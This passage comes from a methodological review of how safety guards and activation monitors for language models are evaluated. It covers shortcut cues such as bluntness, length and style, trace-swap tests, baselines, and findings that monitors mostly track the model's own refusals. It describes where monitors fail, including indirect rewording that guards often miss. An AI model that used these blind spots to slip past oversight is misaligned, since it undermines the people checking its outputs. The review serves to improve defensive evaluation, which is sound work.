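| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests the model refused: flagged | Indirect requests the model answered: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
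| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

The guards' catch rate on these indirect requests was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high when the model refused as when it answered. The last two columns contain different requests, so topic could explain part of that gap. The first two columns contain the same requests worded differently, so they are better evidence that the guards treat bluntness as a sign of harm.

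Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly. Karne took the average difference in activations between the blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests, and added it to the activations for harmful indirect requests that the model had answered. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 96%, even though the text was unchanged and the added difference came only from harmless requests.

Training data can remove one shortcut and create another. After fine-tuning on all three versions of the harmful requests, Qwen3Guard caught 98% of the held-out indirect requests that the model answered, but it also flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect requests, up from 0.6%. The fine-tuning data contained indirect wording only with the label "unsafe". Adding harmless requests in the same three styles reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, with recall at 89%.

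### Length, formatting and source style

An evaluator can test how well length alone predicts the labels by training a logistic regression on only the number of tokens. If the regression's AUROC is close to the detector's, the detector's AUROC is weak evidence that the detector recognises harm. I expect length to matter most when the safe items are mainly short refusals.

This test has been applied to wrong answers to mathematics problems but only proposed for harmful content. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length alone predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. Counting words that suggest doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, but this fell to 0.474 after adjusting for length, so the count was mostly measuring length.

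The evaluator can then sort items into narrow length bands and compare each unsafe item only with safe items in the same band. If the detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on all items but 0.76 within bands, and length alone had 0.90 on all items, much of the 0.94 would come from differences in length. Matching keeps mostly long refusals and short harmful answers, which may be unusual. Including full, harmless answers to ordinary questions would give more safe items similar in length to the unsafe ones.

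*TRACE*, the method that steers activations away from harmful output, reports results for safe and harmful responses in five groups by length. On one dataset, most of its false alarms fall in the longest fifth of safe responses. The method may be relying on length as a shortcut, or false alarms may accumulate as usual because longer responses are checked more times.

The pooled probe by Chrabąszcz and colleagues needs the same check, because a longer trace gives every feature more chances to reach a high value.

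Judges can have length biases too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) checked for one by looking only at refusals, so that the difference between refusing and complying couldn't affect the result. Longer refusals did not get safer scores, but 96.3% of the refusals had the safest possible score, which left little room for length to make a difference.

Formatting is easier to change without changing the harmful content. Software can remove the numbers, headings and bold type from a harmful answer and leave every word in place, or add them to a harmless one. Schwarz ran a related test on prompts by inserting spaces or underscores, which lowered one probe's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.732 and 0.721, respectively. But the probe read only the first 64 tokens, and the edits made every request longer than that, so the drop may come from the text that was cut off.

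Feng and colleagues say developers commonly get safe responses from models with safety training and harmful ones from models without it. A detector can then use the source model's style as a cue. Suppose half the outputs come from a model that is unsafe 10% of the time and half from one that is unsafe 80% of the time. A classifier that recognises only which model wrote the text would be right on 85% of items. Scoring each source model's outputs separately removes this advantage. The benchmark *TRACE* would allow this test, because two of its four source models had their refusals suppressed.

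### Swapping and cutting reasoning traces

A detector that reads both the prompt and the reasoning trace may respond mostly to the prompt. An evaluator can test this by keeping the prompt and replacing the trace with one that the same model wrote for the same prompt but that led to the opposite outcome. This test is a proposal, but a method for producing such traces already exists.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each trace, using four open models. For some prompts, one trace almost always led to refusal and another almost always led to compliance. The swap test could use prompts like these.

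1. Sample several traces per prompt and several responses per trace, and label the responses without showing the judge the traces.
2. Keep prompts with one trace that nearly always leads to an unsafe response and one that nearly always leads to a safe response.
3. Score both traces with the same prompt.
4. Count how often the detector gives the higher score to the trace that led to harm.

A detector that uses only the prompt gives both traces in a pair the same score, so it would get 50% with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 over all prompts but ranks only 130 of 200 pairs correctly (65%, with an interval of 58% to 71%). The trace helps, but much of the 0.90 probably comes from the prompts. In Schwarz's results, good ranking within pairs didn't prevent false alarms, which is a reason to also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

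The test covers only prompts that the model sometimes answers safely and sometimes unsafely. Ri and colleagues found that these are a minority, so the result won't represent performance on all traffic. The test is also better suited to detectors that predict the response than to detectors that judge the trace, because two traces with opposite outcomes could both be harmful. Testing a detector that judges traces requires pairs whose traces have different labels.

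Even natural pairs can contain a shortcut. On one prompt, a small distilled model almost always complied when its trace began by "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused in all 15 attempts when the trace began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. A detector could pass the swap test by learning these two openings, so the evaluator should also report results with the first sentence removed.

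The end of a trace often makes the final response easy to predict. For example, the model may write "I should decline this", and a detector can predict the response from that sentence alone. A provider that checks the complete trace can legitimately use this cue, but accurate predictions based on it don't show that the detector recognises harm in the reasoning or could have stopped the model earlier.

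A second proposal is to delete the closing decision from a trace and score the trace again, then repeat the test with a different sentence of similar length deleted as a control. If recall falls from 85% to 60% without the decision but only to 83% without the other sentence, the detector depends heavily on the stated decision. The sentence labels that Kakkar and colleagues published could guide other deletions, such as removing only the sentences that supply harmful knowledge. However, HarmThoughts has no safe traces, so those would have to come from elsewhere.

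For an activation probe, the source model has to be rerun when text is deleted from the middle of the trace, or when the whole trace is removed for the four-input comparison. Cutting text from the end requires no rerun, because a token's activations don't depend on later text.

### When edited text is unnatural

Editing a reasoning trace may change the response that follows it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into reasoning traces to suppress elements that had appeared in over 99% of normal answers. With the hints, the Qwen models included those elements less than 15% of the time. To find out what a model would do after an edited trace, an evaluator therefore has to sample new responses and label them. The original response's label is still useful for measuring how much worse a detector performs when it can't read part of the original trace.

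An edit can also produce text that no model would write. A refusal pasted into the middle of a recipe, or a trace that stops halfway through an argument, may be unlike anything in the detector's training data. The verdict could then change because the text is strange, not because of the cue. Control edits, such as inserting an irrelevant sentence about Paris, partly address this problem, but that sentence may be strange in a different way from a misplaced refusal.

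Natural pairs, such as two traces sampled from the same prompt, avoid the problem but give less control over what differs between them. People who don't know the detector's verdicts should check a sample of the edited items to see whether the text reads naturally and the harm is unchanged. Karne had two people and two language models check the reworded requests. The people confirmed that the aim was unchanged but were less consistent at telling the direct version from the blunt one, so the contrast between the indirect version and the other two is more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

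## Choosing baselines and attributing a gain

A detector can pass every cue test and still outperform other detectors for reasons unrelated to its method, such as more relevant training data, a larger base model, or training labels that follow the same policy as the test labels. Each baseline below tests one of these explanations.

| Baseline | How it works | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
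| Always flag | Flags every item | F1 is high only because many items are unsafe |
| Prompt only | The same detector, trained without the output | The request alone predicts the label |
| Word-frequency classifier | Logistic regression on weighted word counts | The two classes use different vocabulary |
| Sentence embeddings | A small classifier on the output of a general-purpose text encoder | Any good representation of the text would do as well |
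| Prompted general model | A capable language model with a written policy | The task needs no special training |
| Current guard | The best available guard at a matched threshold | Existing detectors are already as good |
| Current guard, retrained | The same guard, fine-tuned on the new detector's training rows | The gain comes from the data and labels |
| Source model's own refusal | Counts each refusal as a flag | The detector mostly catches what the model already declines |

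The refusal baseline in this form suits detectors of harmful prompts. For response-level detectors, it has to be reversed to flag every response that isn't a refusal, because refusals are usually safe. The reversed baseline could do well on a test set that contains only harmful prompts.

### Cheap classifiers and prompted models

A word-frequency classifier costs almost nothing to train, and its score can change how impressive another result looks.

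*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives an example from a related task, judging whether a described situation breaks a rule. Its audit includes 208 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair describe the same scenario, but one has a rule that permits it and the other has a rule that prohibits it. A direction in a model's activations scored 0.964 on an ordinary benchmark but 0.502, or chance, on these pairs. A direction fitted to such pairs scored 0.736, slightly above the 0.71 from a baseline that used only simple cues in the rule. A small neural network using the same activations scored 0.887, so the activations contained information that the cues missed.

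A prompted general model is a harder baseline for a probe to beat. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o. Their data included 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. They asked the model, for example, whether a passage contained violence, and scored the passage by the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No".

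Asking the model a yes-or-no question was a strong baseline, and probes beat it only with enough labelled examples. The researchers needed the fewest labels when they first asked the question and then trained a probe on the activations at the last token. Combining this probe with the model's yes-or-no score did not substantially improve on the better of the two.

The prompted baseline could probably have been stronger. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions and did not let the model reason before answering. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the question made their moderation results worse. A prompted baseline should also include the policy used to label the test data, since including it made a large difference to GPT-4o's results in the ReasoningShield tests.

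They also did not compare their probes with a fine-tuned monitor, though they mention anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best methods.

### A baseline that is too weak

Retraining a guard on the same examples is often the most informative control, but only if the retraining goes well. The labels-only baseline in *GuardReasoner* looks too weak at 8 billion parameters, as it did at the two smaller sizes.

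On prompts, learning to reason seems to improve F1 by 14.2 points over the baseline trained on all four datasets, but by only 6.1 points over a version trained on one of them. If a baseline scores lower than a simpler version of itself, the evaluator needs to find out why before crediting a new method with the gain over that baseline.

### Dividing up a gain

Suppose a paper reports that a new trace detector has an F1 of 0.80 and an off-the-shelf response guard has 0.65, and attributes the 15-point gain to reading the trace. The two detectors also differ in architecture, training data and labels. To isolate the effect of reading the trace, an evaluator can train the new architecture on the final responses from the same outputs, with the same labels.

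| Detector | Input | Trained on the new labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf guard | Prompt and response | No | 0.65 |
| New architecture | Prompt and response | Yes | 0.75 |
| New architecture | Prompt and trace | Yes | 0.80 |

Only 5 of the 15 points can be credited to the trace, because the other 10 come without it. Retraining the off-the-shelf guard on the same rows would show where those 10 come from. If the retrained guard reached 0.73, 8 points would come from the training data and labels and 2 from the architecture.

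Even the 5-point gap could be due to chance or a looser threshold, so interpreting it requires matched thresholds and a paired test. The gap also reflects the effect of replacing the response with the trace, so measuring what the trace adds to the response requires the four-input design.

The trace's contribution can also depend on the detector's training, because a trace helps only a detector that can interpret it. Suppose the off-the-shelf guard, without retraining, scores only 0.55 on traces. Reading traces then lowers its score by 10 points but raises the new detector's by 5. The 5-point gain is the relevant figure for a provider that plans to train its own detector, while a provider that plans to run an existing guard on traces should expect a loss.

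### Comparing activation monitors with refusal

In October 2026, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar applied most of these baselines to activation monitors to test whether the monitors detect harm or just reproduce the source model's refusal decisions. The study covers harmful prompts, not harmful outputs, so its results don't show how well response-level or reasoning-level detectors work, but its controls can be reused for outputs.

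The study covers 15 open models from four developers and 38 activation readers, which are different methods of turning a model's activations into a harm score for a prompt. Every reader used activations from one of two token positions. The first is the last token of the user's instruction, where the model has processed the whole request. The second is the last token before the reply, which is part of the fixed text that opens the model's turn. Activations there can also reflect the reply the model is about to give.

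The main test set has 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that the harmful ones sound more innocent and the harmless ones more suspicious. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set each reader's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted how many harmful prompts the reader caught.

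| Detector (medians over 15 models) | Training examples | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | None | – | 32.1% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 4,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 4,000 | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 200 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 200 | 0.779 | 43.9% |
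| Llama Guard 3 | None from this study | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The existing method Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with two averages, one from harmful prompts that the model refused and one from harmless prompts that it answered.

The linear probe and the embedding classifier are both logistic regressions trained on the same rows, so they differ only in how they represent the text. They perform almost identically. If the word-frequency baseline had been the only comparison, the probe's AUROC lead of 0.06 over it would have looked like evidence that activations contain special information about harm. The probe's one clear advantage was on harmful requests framed as a persuasive argument, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, with a clear lead on all 15 models.

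The choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold also matters. When the threshold was set only on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the linear probe caught 47 points more than the model's refusals did, and a small neural network on sentence embeddings caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

### Where the gain over refusal comes from

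Across models, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful prompts just before the reply, compared with 32% for refusal. These medians differ by 12 points, but the median gain within a model was only 7.4 points, because the two medians come from different models. The gain was clearly above zero in 12 models and clearly below zero in none.

A simple equation shows where any gain of this kind comes from. Suppose the model refuses a share r of the harmful prompts. The reader flags a share h_ref of the refused prompts and a share h_ans of the answered ones. It therefore catches r × h_ref + (1 − r) × h_ans in total, and subtracting r gives

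gain = (1 − r) × h_ans − r × (1 − h_ref)

The first term counts the harmful prompts that the model answered and the reader caught, and the second counts those that the model refused and the reader missed. The table shows the calculation for two models, using their published rates.

| Per 1,000 harmful prompts | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | 321 | 637 |
| Answered, but caught by the reader | 183 (27% of 679) | 44 (12% of 363) |
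| Refused, but missed by the reader | 19 (6% of 321) | 76 (12% of 637) |
| Gain | +164 | −32 |

Every gain therefore depends on prompts counted as answered, some of which the model may not have answered. The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for a list of standard phrases. They then had a language model review 135 of the replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others refused in different words or gave a partial or sanitised reply.

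Much of the gain is therefore probably an improvement over the phrase search, not over the model's own behaviour. The review didn't focus on prompts that the reader had flagged, so the exact share is unknown. The researchers also read the openings of 12 replies to flagged prompts, and three or four complied outright. Before using refusal as a baseline, an evaluator should have a judge read the full replies.

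### A test based on disagreements between models

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether the readers' scores follow the model's own decision. For a pair of models, A and B, they kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. On these prompts, let a be the AUROC of A's reader for predicting which ones A refused, and b the AUROC of B's reader for predicting which ones B refused. The disagreement statistic is

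D = a + b − 1

Suppose both readers give every prompt the same score, as two copies of a text classifier would. If that score ranks A's refusals above B's 70% of the time, a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, because B answered every prompt that A refused. D is then 0. If each reader instead predicts its own model's refusals and both AUROCs are 0.7, D is 0.4. If one model tends to refuse more than the other, D changes little, because this pushes a and b in opposite directions.

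On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a D of 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal had a D of 0.49. The 38 readers fell into two groups. Those with a D of 0.18 or less had a median gain over refusal of at most 3 points, and those with a D of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points.

Two other results support the view that the better readers track the decision to refuse. Readers built directly from the difference between refused and answered prompts caught about as much as Latent Guard. When the linear probe just before the reply was trained on more examples labelled for harm, its result fell from 8.2 points above refusal to 2.5 points below it. More labels should have helped if the gain had come from recognising harm.

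Such a reader can predict refusal early and with little compute, but it is a poor independent check because it will often miss the unsafe requests that the model complies with. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found the same weakness in its activation monitors, so recall on requests the model answered is worth reporting separately.

Some of the harm in the answered prompts was detectable. A commercial model called Jev, given a written definition of harm and a few examples, caught 66.8% of all harmful prompts and 52% of those that a typical model answered. Its developer hasn't published its size or training data, so it is hard to say why it did better.

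A low D doesn't prove that a reader detects harm, because a decision pattern shared by all models would also leave D near 0. The researchers tested only simple readers at two positions, and each threshold depended on about 24 harmless prompts.

An evaluator could apply the disagreement test to outputs by labeling responses as safe or unsafe, instead of recording refusals, and keeping the prompts to which one model responded safely and the other unsafely. A prompt-only detector, trained once and used for both models, would have a D of exactly 0. A detector with a clearly positive D must be using information about the particular model or its output. A probe that predicts unsafe responses is meant to follow the model's decision.

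### Does ConsisGuard's gain come from its method?

A gain can also come from synthetic training data that a paper introduces along with a new method. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the data and the method. Their method addresses cases where a guard identifies harm in its reasoning but still gives a verdict of "safe".

ConsisGuard has two stages. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 receives a policy, a text and its correct label, and writes reasoning that leads to the label. An automated evaluator scores whether the reasoning applies the policy and supports the verdict, and the researchers discard low-scoring examples and train the guard on the rest. In the second stage, the researchers find the attention heads most involved in writing the reasoning and those most involved in the verdict. They then train the guard to keep each group's average activation,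 and the difference between the two averages, close to reference values from consistent examples.

One experiment tested whether the gain came only from extra data by comparing three versions trained on equal amounts of synthetic data: unfiltered examples, filtered examples, and filtered examples with the second stage (the full method). The full method had the highest F1 at every amount of data. In another control, aligning randomly chosen heads or the last layer helped less than aligning the selected heads.

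The component ablation shows how much each part is worth for the 7-billion-parameter guard.

| Average F1 | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 68.05 |
| Without the first stage | 75.90 | 77.85 |
| Without the second stage | 81.10 | 80.78 |
| Full method | 81.58 | 81.65 |

The full method scores 13.6 points higher than the base model on responses, but removing the second stage lowers the score by only 0.87 points. The equal-data comparison is reasonable evidence that extra data doesn't explain this smaller difference. However, the published results don't include confidence intervals or repeated training runs, and a difference below one point could easily come from the random seed.

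The explanation for the gain is also uncertain. A version trained with direct preference optimization had a higher consistency score on responses than the full method (9.71 against 9.42) but a lower F1 (80.88 against 81.65). More consistent reasoning therefore doesn't always mean better detection. The consistency scores also come from the same kind of evaluator that selected the training examples, so they are weak independent evidence.

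The most important missing control is a guard trained on the same examples with labels alone. Without this control, the ablations can't show that the guard needed to learn any reasoning. In the LeanGuard experiments, a model of about 1 billion parameters did equally well without learning reasoning.

The main version of ConsisGuard scores 0.43 points higher than GuardReasoner on responses, but it starts from a Qwen model, while GuardReasoner starts from a Llama model. When Wang and colleagues built ConsisGuard from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 80.86, which is 0.36 points below GuardReasoner. Both guards were trained on examples from the same collection, so the choice of base model probably explains the lead. The ablations make it unlikely that extra data explains the second stage's small gain, but they don't establish that ConsisGuard is a better way to train a guard.

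### Common claims and the evidence they need

The table gives the minimum evidence for four common claims. Each claim also needs response or trace labels that match it, and enough items to rule out chance.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasoning adds signal" | The same architecture, trained on the same rows with and without the trace, catches more unsafe responses with it at the same false-alarm rate. The judge labelled the responses without reading the traces. | A trace detector beats an off-the-shelf response guard. |
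| "Works on unseen attacks" | The developers kept a whole class of attacks, and the requests used to test it, out of training and threshold setting. The detector catches the unsafe responses that these attacks produce, without flagging many harmless items in the same format. | High recall on new prompts that use familiar attack methods. |
| "Beats current guards" | The detector has higher recall than the best current guards, with thresholds set on the same safe items and the same policy where a guard accepts one. If the claim is about the method, it also beats one of those guards retrained on the same rows. | A higher F1 than an old guard with its default settings. |
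| "Detects earlier" | The detector flags a larger share of all unsafe outputs by a fixed number of tokens, with false alarms counted over every check on complete safe outputs. The lead remains on outputs that a prompt-only detector misses. | An early average position among the outputs that the detector caught. |
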